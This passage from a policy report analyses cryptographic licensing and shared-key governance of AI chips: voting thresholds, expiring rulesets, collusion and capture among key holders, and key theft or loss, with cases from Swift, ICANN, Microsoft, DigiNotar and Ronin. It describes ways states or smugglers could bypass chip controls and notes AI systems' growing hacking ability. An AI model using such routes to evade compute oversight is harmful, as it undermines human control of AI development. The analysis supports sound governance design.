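The alternative is to vote. A new ruleset would need k of n votes, and some states could have more votes than others. Even a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get a vote. But a winning coalition could write rules against a particular country, for example by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly in that country, or by threatening to do so until it shared its technology. A major state would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block a change by itself.

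Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block a change, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number required to pass it, but it should be n − k + 1. If there are 10 votes and a change needs 7, a state with 3 votes cannot block it because the other 7 are enough to pass it, so the state needs 4.

Small states can also end up with votes that make no difference. Suppose two rival powers have four votes each, two smaller states have one each, and a change needs seven. Each power can block a change, because the other three states have only six votes. The two powers together have eight, enough to pass a change without help, so the smaller states never affect the result. If a change needed nine votes, the powers would have to persuade at least one smaller state, and the two smaller states could block a change together.

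One clear advantage of voting is that a large majority could restrain a state that was using AI to gain power over the rest. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they did not know which of them would be the one gaining power. That uncertainty may be hard to imagine for the United States or China, since both already have a good idea of who is ahead.

### Updates that expire

A device locks when its ruleset expires, so owners cannot keep using an old one. Aarne and Petrie would have early versions expire after a short period, such as one month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and would lengthen that period as the firmware became more reliable.

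Petrie and Aarne describe another method, in which each operating licence is valid only on a specified firmware version or later. Both methods require the device to measure time. A secure clock is better for this than a count of the chip's cycles, because an owner could leave a chip idle to save up cycles and use them later under the old rules. Since the update doesn't require the data centre to send anything out, it could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries information in only one direction.

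Aarne and Petrie also considered relying on reports instead of expiry dates. Owners would prove which version of the rules their devices were running, and other states would retaliate if it was out of date. But if devices could return to an earlier version, an owner could install the new rules, prove it, then go back. If they could not, a state could secretly delay its update until everyone else had installed theirs, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

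Expiry dates create a serious problem if every approver must sign each new ruleset. If one refuses, every device in the world locks a few weeks later. An approver could demand almost anything by threatening not to sign. The threat would be even stronger if that approver had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because they would keep running when everyone else's stopped.

This is why Aarne and Petrie want a smaller group to be able to extend the current rules. With five approvers and extensions by any three, one approver can still block a change, but it takes three refusing to extend the rules to shut everything down. The trade-off applies to extensions too, with k = 3. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage if it won fairer sharing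 of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

### Signing two versions at once

If a ruleset is too easy to extend, an approver can cheat. Suppose extending one takes only one signature, and all five approvers sign a stricter ruleset after discovering a new danger. One of them could secretly extend the old ruleset as well and keep using it in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

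Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies:

- **Require more signatures for an extension.** This forces the cheat to find partners, but it also makes it easier to block an honest extension.
- **Check which version each chip is running.** Remote attestation can show this, and the chip can refuse to go back to an earlier version. But a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre.
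- **Control the signing keys.** Each approver could keep its key inside a flexHEG device that numbered everything it signed and refused to sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details.

Separate signatures would help here as well. If inspectors found a chip running the old rules, they could see from the extension who had signed it. An approver would find it much harder to prove that it had not signed something because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, it would probably need evidence from every device that contained its key.

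### A minimum that nobody can take away

A baseline ruleset limits the damage when the holders refuse to sign. If the current ruleset or licence expires, the device still allows a minimum amount of computation instead of shutting down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights and suggests two things it could protect.

Two kinds of computation could be exempt from licensing. The first is any computation on a small cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside world. The size limit could roughly match what a criminal could build from consumer graphics cards, since restricting anything smaller would achieve little. The second is any job on an approved list, whatever its size, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might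 then never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply.

With a baseline, it still takes n − k + 1 holders to stop a lawful user, but they can block much less of what that user does. A hospital could keep using its diagnostic model through a political dispute, but a company could not continue training a new frontier model. Voting systems would be easier to accept, because an outvoted state would keep some use of its chips. A baseline might even make the power to extend a ruleset unnecessary. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would agree to indefinitely lose the ability to do frontier research.

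One possibility is to deliberately give every approver a veto over frontier development, on the grounds that its risks could affect all of humanity. This is more plausible with a baseline that protects the services people already use from being shut down by a veto.

The main technical problem is that if nobody can take the baseline away from an owner, nobody can make the owner accept an update that fixes a security flaw in it. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later, and better training methods could let a small cluster do things the designers had thought impossible at that size. The baseline has to be strict enough for the agreement to restrain owners, but generous enough to protect them. Someone also has to decide which jobs to approve, and a state that could approve its own could easily get around the rules.

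### Rules about changing the rules

An update can also change who signs the next one. In a 2025 talk, Dalrymple wanted a quorum to be able to change the quorum, so that one country or a small group could start the system and add others later without making new chips. This is also a weakness, because if any three of five states can approve any update, three of them can sign one that removes the other two. The remaining three could then reduce the number of required signatures to one.

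Changes to the list of signers therefore need a higher threshold than ordinary changes, probably unanimous agreement. However, requiring unanimity would let a member that had begun to abuse its position block its own removal.

Limits on what future rules could do might protect an outvoted state from discrimination. But like a permanent ban on kill switches, they would need a definition that a machine could apply. A rule that slowed every chip with a certain type of memory would look neutral, even if only one country used that memory.

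A ratchet is a simpler limit, under which the rules can only become more permissive. (The 2024 Petrie design uses the word for a different mechanism, the counter that stops a chip from loading older firmware.) A ratchet needs no test of what counts as permissive, because if updates are voluntary and the old rules never expire, owners will install a new ruleset only when it lets them do more. Holders who refuse to sign can then block new permissions but cannot take away existing ones.

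The drawback is that nobody can add a restriction when a new danger appears, or force owners to fix a flaw. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet being used after a major AI accident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. The first chips would refuse every job above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Older chips would be free of these limits, so the new ones might go first to data centres that only run approved models. A mistaken exception would be permanent, which is a good reason to require many signatures.

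States could also do without a common rulemaker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own devices into a ruleset for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. Two rivals could take turns doing this, a few devices at a time. Each would renew its commitment well before the old one expired, so a missed renewal would give the other state some warning. Neither state could impose a rule on the other or make it renew.

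### No working system yet

No working system appears to let several independent parties jointly license hardware. Ansari found no prototype for joint approval of training runs as of April 2026, and no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips. Open questions include how to choose the signatories, how they should manage their keys, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

People already divide keys for other purposes. *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* describes services for stakers, people who put up money to help run the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. These services divide a staker's key among several computers and keep working as long as more than two-thirds of the computers are honest. This is good evidence that the cryptography is practical. It is weaker evidence that dividing keys would work between states, because a staker wants all the computers to cooperate,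 while a state may have good reasons to refuse a rival's request.

Joint signing also adds delay, but a few seconds hardly matter for a licence that lasts for days. The number of signatures could be a bigger problem. If a million chips each had 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks, and every block needed two licences a day, the chips would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Under a 3 of 5 rule, three states would have to take part in signing each one. No official could review requests that fast, so each state would have to let a computer sign according to a policy, and the states would negotiate over the policy. A flexHEG ruleset needs only one set of signatures for all the chips that use it, perhaps once every three months, which gives each state time to read what it is signing.

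## Collusion and capture among key holders

A chip can count key holders' signatures but cannot check whether the holders decided independently. Collusion means holders agree to misuse their joint power, for example by licensing each other's violations or shutting down a rival. Capture means an outsider gains control of a holder's decisions through a legal order, a threat or a bribe. Protection against key theft does not help against capture, because the outsider may never need to take the key.

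Collusion and capture both leave fewer independent decision-makers than there are key holders. Suppose any three of five holders can license a chip, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to sign an abusive licence in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9%. If three of them always do what one government wants, and that government has the same 10% chance of being willing, the chance rises to 10%, even though the licence still needs three of the five holders.

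### Two approvers against a third

Under the plan that Aarne and Petrie recommend for flexHEG devices, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the current one. With three approvers, A, B and C, any two can therefore deny an extension. They could use this power to extort the third:

1. The current ruleset expires on 31 March, and the three have not agreed on a new one.
2. A and B refuse to sign an extension unless C gives them its best AI model.
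3. C signs, but one signature is not enough, so C's chips lock on 1 April.
4. C can still veto any new ruleset, but a veto does not restart its chips.

A and B could avoid most of the harm from their own threat. The ruleset expires on their chips at the same time as on C's, but an extension is only a signed file, so they could secretly sign one and install it in their own data centres. C's chips might accept the same file, but C would first have to get a copy. C would then have reason to accept almost any demand less harmful than the shutdown. A baseline ruleset would leave C with less to lose.

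A recent dispute in the European Union shows that states do bargain over renewals. EU sanctions on more than 3,000 people and companies over Russia's war in Ukraine used to lapse every six months unless all member states renewed them. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reports that on 14 September envoys failed to agree and postponed the deadline by a week. According to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026), the states then agreed to a 36-month extension in return for removing two billionaires, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, from the list. Latvia had strongly opposed this.

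France and Luxembourg each intervened for a man on the EU's Russia sanctions list for reasons that had little to do with whether he belonged there. France asked for Usmanov's removal as part of a deal with Azerbaijan to release a prisoner, according to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026). Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) reports that Luxembourg intervened for Fridman, who was suing the country for a huge sum.

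A chip ruleset that expired every three months would allow this kind of bargaining four times a year. Longer-lasting rulesets would allow it less often, but any flaws in the old rules would also stay in force longer. The comparison is imperfect because a lapse in the sanctions would have freed the people on the list, while a lapse in a ruleset would stop lawful owners from using their chips, which probably makes refusing to extend a ruleset a stronger threat.

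### Three holders under one legal system

Suppose the five holders are an American chipmaker, an American university, an American security laboratory, and government agencies in Japan and Brazil, and any three can license a chip. If the US government can legally order the three American holders to sign, it can license any chip without asking Japan or Brazil, even though the holders come from three countries. If it can order them not to sign, it can block any license, because only two holders are left.

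It is more useful to count the governments that would have to act than the holders:

| How the five holders are divided among legal systems | Governments needed to reach three signatures |
|---|---|
| Three in one, one in each of two others | 1 |
| Two in one, two in another, one in a third | 2 |
| One in each of five | 3 |

Stopping a chip also takes three holders under a 3 of 5 rule, so the same numbers apply. This fits a broader argument in Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) that a state with legal authority over a global network's main hub can cut others off from the network. If the hubs are in several states, those states may have to cooperate to do so.

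### What happened at Swift

Swift, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is one of Farrell and Newman's main examples. European and American banks founded it in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By Swift's account, about 2,400 shareholders from around the world elect its 25 directors, and the central banks of the G-10, a group of large economies, oversee it. The central banks of Russia and China belong to a wider forum set up in 2012 to share information about that oversight.

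Governments could still use the network against some of its users despite its shared ownership, because Swift is a Belgian company and must obey EU law. In March 2012, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) added one short paragraph to the EU's sanctions on Iran, banning the supply of financial messaging services to listed Iranian entities. Swift (2012) announced the same day that it had instructions to cut off the sanctioned banks. It cut off seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022, according to the Banque de France. The Russian central bank had a place in the forum but no veto. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission announced plans to remove about 60 more Russian banks.

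An episode in 2018 is more worrying for a system of divided keys. The United States had reimposed sanctions on Iran, and the EU had passed a "blocking statute" to stop European companies from complying with them. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that the US government told Swift it could face sanctions itself if it did not comply. Swift suspended some Iranian banks, saying only that it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. Swift cites an EU regulation that required its other disconnections of Iranian and Russian banks, but cites none for this one.

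Swift's stated reason may have been sincere, but the timing suggests that a foreign government's threat influenced it more than the law of its home jurisdiction. The table above is therefore a best case, since one government may be able to pressure holders in several countries. A captured holder can also pass on information. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) reports that the US Treasury used Swift's data to investigate terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. A government might want a chip registry for similar reasons.

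Swift has many owners but only one management, so a government that wants to cut off a bank has to pressure only one organisation. Five key holders with separate managements in five countries would be harder to control. A cutoff would also have different consequences, because a bank without Swift can send payment instructions by slower means, while a fail-closed chip without a licence does nothing.

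### Who looks after the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures leads back to one key for the "root zone", the top level of the system. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, manages this key and invites outsiders, called trusted community representatives, to help.

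Fourteen cryptographic officers attend ceremonies at which ICANN uses the root key. Each brings a key that opens a safety deposit box containing a smart card needed to operate the signing device. The officers also watch for anything irregular. Seven other people keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup copy of the root key after a disaster.

In its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, asks for unpaid volunteers with good judgment from as wide a range of countries and cultures as possible. Staff of ICANN, its affiliate PTI and Verisign, a company that helps run the root zone, cannot serve. Candidates go through background checks, and ICANN publishes the names and countries of those it selects. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* currently lists 21 people from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sweden and Zimbabwe,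 with only three from the United States.

This is good evidence that an organisation can find competent people in many legal systems and keep such an arrangement going for years. The outsiders also make secret misuse harder. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the representatives writes that witnesses help build public trust in the key.

The representatives are less independent than the list of countries suggests. ICANN chooses them, keeps its discussions of candidates private and can dismiss any who miss a year of ceremonies. The signing devices are in ICANN's facilities in the United States. A government that wanted to misuse the key would probably pressure ICANN, and the representatives could refuse to take part or warn the public.

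Their job is also much easier than a chip key holder's would be. They check that a routine procedure follows the script, and don't have to decide whether a rival country should be able to use the internet. A panel of respected engineers could probably confirm that a signature made with chip keys followed the agreed procedure, but it would be in a weaker position if the United States and China disagreed about what to sign.

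### Rules that look neutral

A coalition can also harm a state through the rules it writes. Suppose country C's chips are a third as fast as its rivals', so its developers use three times as many. A rule limiting every training run to 60,000 chips would hold C's largest run to a third of the computing power allowed to its rivals, even though the rule names no country.

A limit on total operations would treat slow and fast chips alike, but it would favour the country with the most efficient training methods. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules.

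States could require anyone who proposes a rule to publish an estimate of its effect on each country. This would expose crude discrimination, but an uneven effect does not prove bad intent. If one country's chips were unusually easy to tamper with, a rule restricting those chips would affect that country most and might still be justified.

### Choosing independent holders

The most direct protection against collusion is to choose key holders from rival blocs. The United States and China are unlikely to approve each other's violations as a favour. They might still agree to hold other countries back, so countries outside both blocs need enough signatures to block such a deal.

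The main drawback of requiring more key holders to agree is delay. Suppose each holder has a 90% chance of deciding within a week, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five decide in time is 99%. If all five must decide, it falls to 59%, and with ten holders to 35%. Real negotiations are probably slower, because each state may wait to see what the others offer. Aarne and Petrie warn that slow agreement could be a serious problem when AI is developing quickly. Close allies would agree faster, partly because they are less independent.

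Universities, companies or respected individuals could also hold keys, and might care less about national advantage. But they are subject to some government's laws and usually have less power to resist that government than another state would. According to Farrell and Newman, the US government threatened Jon Postel, an early technical leader of the internet, with criminal sanctions when he tried to set up a global body to regulate it. The government instead gave authority over domain names to ICANN, under a contract that gave the Commerce Department an implicit veto.

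Splitting a state's vote among several of its citizens would not help much either, because Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. A company could also have a conflict of interest, because it may be deciding whether a competitor's chips keep running. Non-state holders seem more useful as witnesses, or as a minority too small to reach the threshold alone.

### Making misuse visible or costly

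A public log could list every licence and extension with the names of its signers. If chips accepted a message only with proof that it was in the log, A and B could not secretly extend the ruleset for themselves. C would see the extension and could install it too, unless A and B had written it to exclude C's devices, in which case everyone could see the exclusion.

Whoever runs the log can stop a licence by refusing to record it, which in practice makes the operator another key holder. Several operators could keep separate logs, with each licence needing an entry in only one, but everyone would then have to watch all of them. A log of individual licences could also reveal how much computing power each company or military had, so the entries might have to hide the owner's identity.

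A log of signatures cannot show whether a signer acted freely or why another holder refused to sign. Holders could agree to log every request and publish a reason for each refusal, but a state that refused in order to get a bribe would be unlikely to give that as its reason.

A veto over new rules would protect the states most exposed to discrimination, such as a country that makes its own unusual chips. But it would not have helped C in the example, because A and B refused to extend the old rules. C would also need the right to extend them alone, perhaps once and for no more than three months, to give it time to negotiate. C could misuse this right to stay on the old rules after a new danger appeared. Every extra veto also gives a state something to bargain with, as the dispute over EU sanctions showed.

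Rotation limits how long a bribed or threatened person can do damage. It does much less against capture by a government that can pressure each successor. Even modest rotation takes time at ICANN, which can make cryptographic officers retire after five years but replaces at most one at each regular ceremony to preserve experience. The people who keep the backup cards have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010. Rotating the states that hold keys would be harder still, because a major power is unlikely to give up its key for several years while a rival keeps one.

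States could also punish misuse with fines, trade sanctions or the loss of signing rights. Aarne and Petrie suggest protections in national law or even constitutions, which could give an official a legal reason to refuse an improper order. But a coalition that can extort a state may also be able to control the decision about what counts as misuse. A penalty for refusing to sign could also force an honest holder to approve something dangerous. Swift's experience in 2018 suggests that a penalty works only if the holder fears it more than the other side's threat.

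### When restraining one state is the purpose

Some people would see a large majority's power to restrain a dangerous state as a reason to build the system. If the other key holders refused to license that state's chips, the state would call it collusion, and the chips would have no way to distinguish collusion from justified restraint.

Swift can also support this view. Its members designed it as a neutral service, but many Europeans think it was right to cut off Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine. A Russian veto might have better protected Swift from political pressure, but it would have made Swift useless for restraining Russia.

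An agreement about what the power is for therefore has to distinguish restraint from collusion. Aarne and Petrie would explicitly limit use of the power to genuine threats to international security. This would rule out demanding C's best model in exchange for an extension, but states could still disagree about whether the model was itself such a threat.

Narrower measures would leave less room for abuse. Suppose a government claims to have lost 20,000 chips, and others suspect it has moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing operating licences to the missing chips. The government's known data centres would keep running, and if the chips really were lost, it would lose nothing more.

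States could also require four of five signatures for any restriction on a single country and make the restriction expire unless four signers renewed it. That would stop two states from extorting a third, which they can do when there are only three approvers. But the restricted country would have a vote too, so it would need only one ally to block the restriction, and a state powerful enough to threaten the others could probably find one.

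## Theft, leak or loss of the keys

Five honest, independent key holders can still lose control of the chips if their keys are stolen or destroyed in a fire. A chip accepts any valid signature, including one made with stolen keys. A fail-closed chip also stops working when valid signatures stop arriving, even if the cause is an accident.

### What each failure does to the chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists three threats to the system outside the chip: theft of the licensing keys, destruction of those keys, and a break in the connection that carries the licences. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware signing key is a fourth threat, and it matters today because that key already exists.

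| Failure | Effect | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the licensing key | The thief can license any chip that accepts the key | Whoever relies on the rules |
| A thief gets the firmware signing key | The thief can sign firmware that alters or disables chips | Owners whose chips install it |
| Nobody can use the licensing key any more | Every fail-closed chip stops for good once its allowance runs out | All owners |
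| The connection fails | Chips stop as their licences expire | Owners who are cut off |

Theft of a licensing key could go unnoticed for years, because lawful owners would still get licences from the real issuer while the thief's customers ran smuggled chips in private. The thief could not use the key to stop anyone's chips, because a licence only gives permission. Theft of the key that signs flexHEG rulesets would be more dangerous, since the thief could sign a ruleset that forbids everything.

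Someone who stole a firmware signing key could sign firmware that disables lawful owners' chips. If the thief managed to install it, the manufacturer would have to supply the repair, signed with the same key that the thief has. A smuggler could use the key to remove the licence check in Petrie's 2024 firmware design, but not the checks built into the circuits of the 2025 design.

The attestation key inside an individual chip is less useful to a thief because it identifies only that chip. However, Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in similar protections on ordinary processors, and that these protections generally do not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

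### What happened when thieves got real keys

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading other people's email using login tokens signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studies major cyber incidents, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims. One was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the chip export controls. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government and business accounts too.

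Microsoft learned of the break-in from the State Department, which had paid extra for detailed logs. The company investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key. The board considered this much worse than a theft with a known cause, because the company could not tell whether it had fixed the weakness that allowed it.

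Theft of a chip licensing key would probably be harder to detect, because lawful chip owners would see nothing unusual, whereas the State Department could see strange activity in its own mailboxes.

An earlier case shows how much harm the response to a breach can do. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that an intruder had used DigiNotar's systems in July 2011 to issue at least 531 false certificates. One for Google exposed the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

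The intruder had also altered records on DigiNotar's servers, so investigators could not be sure they had found every false certificate. The only safe course was to revoke every certificate the affected systems had issued, including those of honest customers. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google stopped trusting DigiNotar, as SecurityWeek reported, and the company went bankrupt.

A licence issuer that lost control of its key would have a similar choice. It could keep using the key, which would let smugglers run their chips, or try to make chips reject it, which would stop honest owners' chips until they had licences under a new key. The issuer might well decide that some smuggling was the lesser harm.

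Nvidia has lost signing keys too. In 2022, hackers leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates, which identify software as Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers. Within hours of one researcher pointing this out, another found malware that carried Nvidia's signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) appears to describe the same theft without naming the company.

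Revoking the certificates risked blocking older, genuine Nvidia drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* reports that a leaked certificate is no longer valid, but that Microsoft usually revokes a certificate only after someone notices malware signed with it.

These certificates were for Windows drivers, not the firmware that a GPU checks when it starts, so the leak is not evidence that a thief could disable Nvidia's AI chips. It does show that an expiry date gives little protection if devices accept expired certificates, and that even a large chip company can fail to keep a signing key secret.

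### How much it helps to share a key

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of getting any particular key. If one key controls the chips, the chance of losing control is 5%. Under a 3 of 5 rule, the thief needs at least three of the five shares:

- The chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%.
- The chance of getting exactly four is 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%.
- The chance of getting all five is 0.05⁵, which is less than 0.0001%.

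The total is about 0.12%, or roughly once in 860 years instead of once in 20. The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has good data on keys of this kind. The calculation also assumes that each theft is independent of the others, which was badly wrong for Ronin.

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network run by the game company Sky Mavis. Its "bridge" held money that users had moved from another network, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine keys. In March 2022, hackers obtained five of the keys and took about $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

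Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys. A fifth belonged to a separate organisation, Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* explains that this arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission. One break-in at Sky Mavis was therefore enough to obtain all five signatures. The company noticed six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

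The table applies the same 5% yearly risk to each organisation in a 5 of 9 scheme:

| Who controls the nine keys | Yearly chance that a thief can make five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine independent organisations | 0.003% |
| One organisation has four, and five others have one each | 1.1% |
| The organisation with four can also sign for one of the others | 5% |

The rule is the same in all three rows, but the last arrangement is no safer than a single key, and an auditor who only counted keys would miss the difference.

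Key holders can share less obvious weaknesses, such as the same security software or maintenance contractor. If a common flaw had a 1% chance each year of exposing all five shares in a 3 of 5 scheme, the total risk would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more holders with the same equipment would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the common flaw. Sky Mavis responded to the theft by increasing the number of keys from nine to 11, with a target of 21 and eventually more than 100, but this helps only if different organisations protect the keys in different ways.

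The 0.12% figure covers one year and assumes that the thief starts again from nothing the next. If the holders never replace their shares, a thief can keep one stolen this year and steal two more later, so the risk for a 3 of 5 scheme over five years is about 8%. If the holders replace all their shares every year, so that old and new ones do not work together, the five-year risk is about 0.6%.

### Lost keys

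People also lose keys by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could secretly decrypt votes together. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost their part of the key. Nobody could count the votes, and heise online's *WTF* reports that the month-long vote had to start again.

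The IACR then changed its rule so that any two of the three trustees' keys would be enough, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, this reduces the chance of having too few keys from 14% to 0.7%. But if a thief also has a 5% chance of getting each key, the chance of stealing enough of them rises from 0.01% to 0.7%. Key holders face the same trade-off over abuse, since a lost key has the same effect as a refusal to sign.

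The association could hold another election, but if a licensing key fixed in the circuits of a million chips were lost, nobody could ever license those chips again. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with strict control over who can enter those places.

Each backup of a key is another copy that could be stolen. Encrypting the backup reduces this risk, but someone then has to protect the key that decrypts it. ICANN divides that job among seven people for the internet's root key. If the governance key were lost, a baseline ruleset would still leave owners some use of their chips.

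### Cut connections

A network failure does less lasting damage because the key still exists. The time owners have to fix it depends on how long licences last and how often chips renew them. If a licence lasts seven days and the chip gets a new one every day, the owner has at least six days to restore the connection. If the chip waits until its licence is about to expire, a failure could stop the chip within hours.

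A failure at the issuer affects every chip that relies on it for licences, while a broken cable affects only one data centre. If all the chips had seven-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates and renewed them at the last moment, about a seventh of them would stop on each day of the outage. If every licence expired at midnight on Sunday, they would all stop together. Issuers should therefore stagger the expiry dates, and chips should renew early.

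An attacker could cause such an outage without access to any key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone could flood landmark servers with traffic until they stopped responding, and a licensing server would have the same weakness. Running the service from several sites would make it harder to block, but each site that could sign licences would give thieves another place to steal a key.

In the 2025 design, a power cut wipes out every allowance, so even long licences would not help after a storm that knocked out both power and communications.

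### Storing and replacing keys

The usual way to protect a signing key is to keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that makes signatures on request without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to the HSM cannot copy the key. *Embedded Off-Switches* and the Microsoft review recommend HSMs or something similar.

DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, but that was not enough because the intruder controlled the servers that requested signatures from it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the module could sign only after someone had activated a key with a smart card, and some of the keys appear to have been active during the break-in. The card for one set of certificates, used for shop payments, was reportedly in a vault the whole time. If so, the intruder could not have signed anything with the key for those certificates.

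The safest licensing key would be inactive almost all the time. This is practical for a flexHEG ruleset, which might need signing only once every three months. Petrie's security blocks could need hundreds of thousands of signatures a second, so their licensing keys would have to be active day and night. The Microsoft review accepts that ordinary HSMs may not cope with some very large systems. Fewer blocks or longer licences would reduce the load.

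Good records would make theft easier to detect. The review recommends that cloud companies record every login token they issue and reject any not in the record. A chip in a disconnected room could not check that record, but an inspector could compare the licences stored on a seized chip with the issuer's records. A valid licence that the issuer had never made would be strong evidence that someone had stolen the key.

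*Embedded Off-Switches* also suggests a different key for each batch of chips. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen each year. With one key for a million chips, there is a 5% chance that a thief can license all of them. With 20 independent keys for 50,000 chips each, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 64%, but each key licenses only a twentieth of the chips. The average number of chips exposed per year is 50,000 in both cases. Batches make small failures more frequent but a total failure much less likely, which seems better because a regulator can look for 50,000 chips more easily than a million. This works only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because twenty keys in the same HSM could all be open to misuse at once.

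Regularly replacing keys, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 key in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. The review concluded that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys, and it recommended automatic replacement, perhaps every month.

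The issuer of chip licences would have an even stronger reason to delay rotating its keys, since a mistake could stop every chip. The issuer could reduce this risk by having chips accept both the old and new keys for a few weeks.

### Keys that nobody can replace

In Petrie's firmware design, an update can give a chip a new public key, which protects the chips of owners who install it. But a smuggler with the stolen private key will keep the old firmware and go on making licences that it accepts, so replacing the key cannot restore control over chips the smuggler already has.

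The 2025 design fixes its public keys in the circuits instead of writing them into the finished chip, where someone could put in the wrong key by accident or on purpose. But nobody can then remove a key after a theft, so the thief can license every chip that accepts it until those chips wear out. Similarly, Ansari writes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the only solution is to replace the hardware.

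There are some ways to soften this conflict between resisting tampering and recovering from theft:

- **Replace the shares.** Holders of a shared key can do this without changing the public key in the chip. It defeats the patient thief, but not one who has already collected enough shares to sign.
- **Use several keys in each chip.** If a chip mixed several types of security block, each signature method would need its own key. A thief would need most of these keys to make a chip useful. But losing one of them could also ruin a chip, if enough of its blocks depended on that key.
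- **Include a spare key.** A chip could have a second public key and a fuse that permanently disables the first. Someone would have to decide who could burn the fuse, and a thief who obtained the spare key would undo the benefit.

Replacing shares looks the most useful because it needs no extra circuits and the holders can do it as often as they like.

### Stronger AI hackers

All the thefts described above happened by 2023. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so a risk of 5% a year may be too low for a key on a connected computer. A threshold scheme is more sensitive to this change than a single key:

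| Yearly risk to each key or share | Single key fails | 3 of 5 scheme fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% |

Doubling the risk to each share from 5% to 10% makes the scheme about seven times as likely to fail. At 20%, splitting the key still helps a lot, but the scheme is slightly less safe than a single key at 5%.

The assumption that each share would have to be stolen independently also becomes harder to defend. A team of human hackers might need months to break into each of five governments. An AI system that found a flaw in software they all used could attack all five on the same day, before any of them could warn the others or replace its share, so replacing the shares every year would not protect against this.

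Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws first, so the risk won't necessarily rise for every key holder. It will probably rise most for holders who are slow to install repairs, and a thief needs keys from only the three weakest of the five holders. A key kept in a vault on a switched-off device is much less exposed to hackers, although they may still deceive the officials who take it out and decide what to sign.

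## Emergency shutdown and the checks on it

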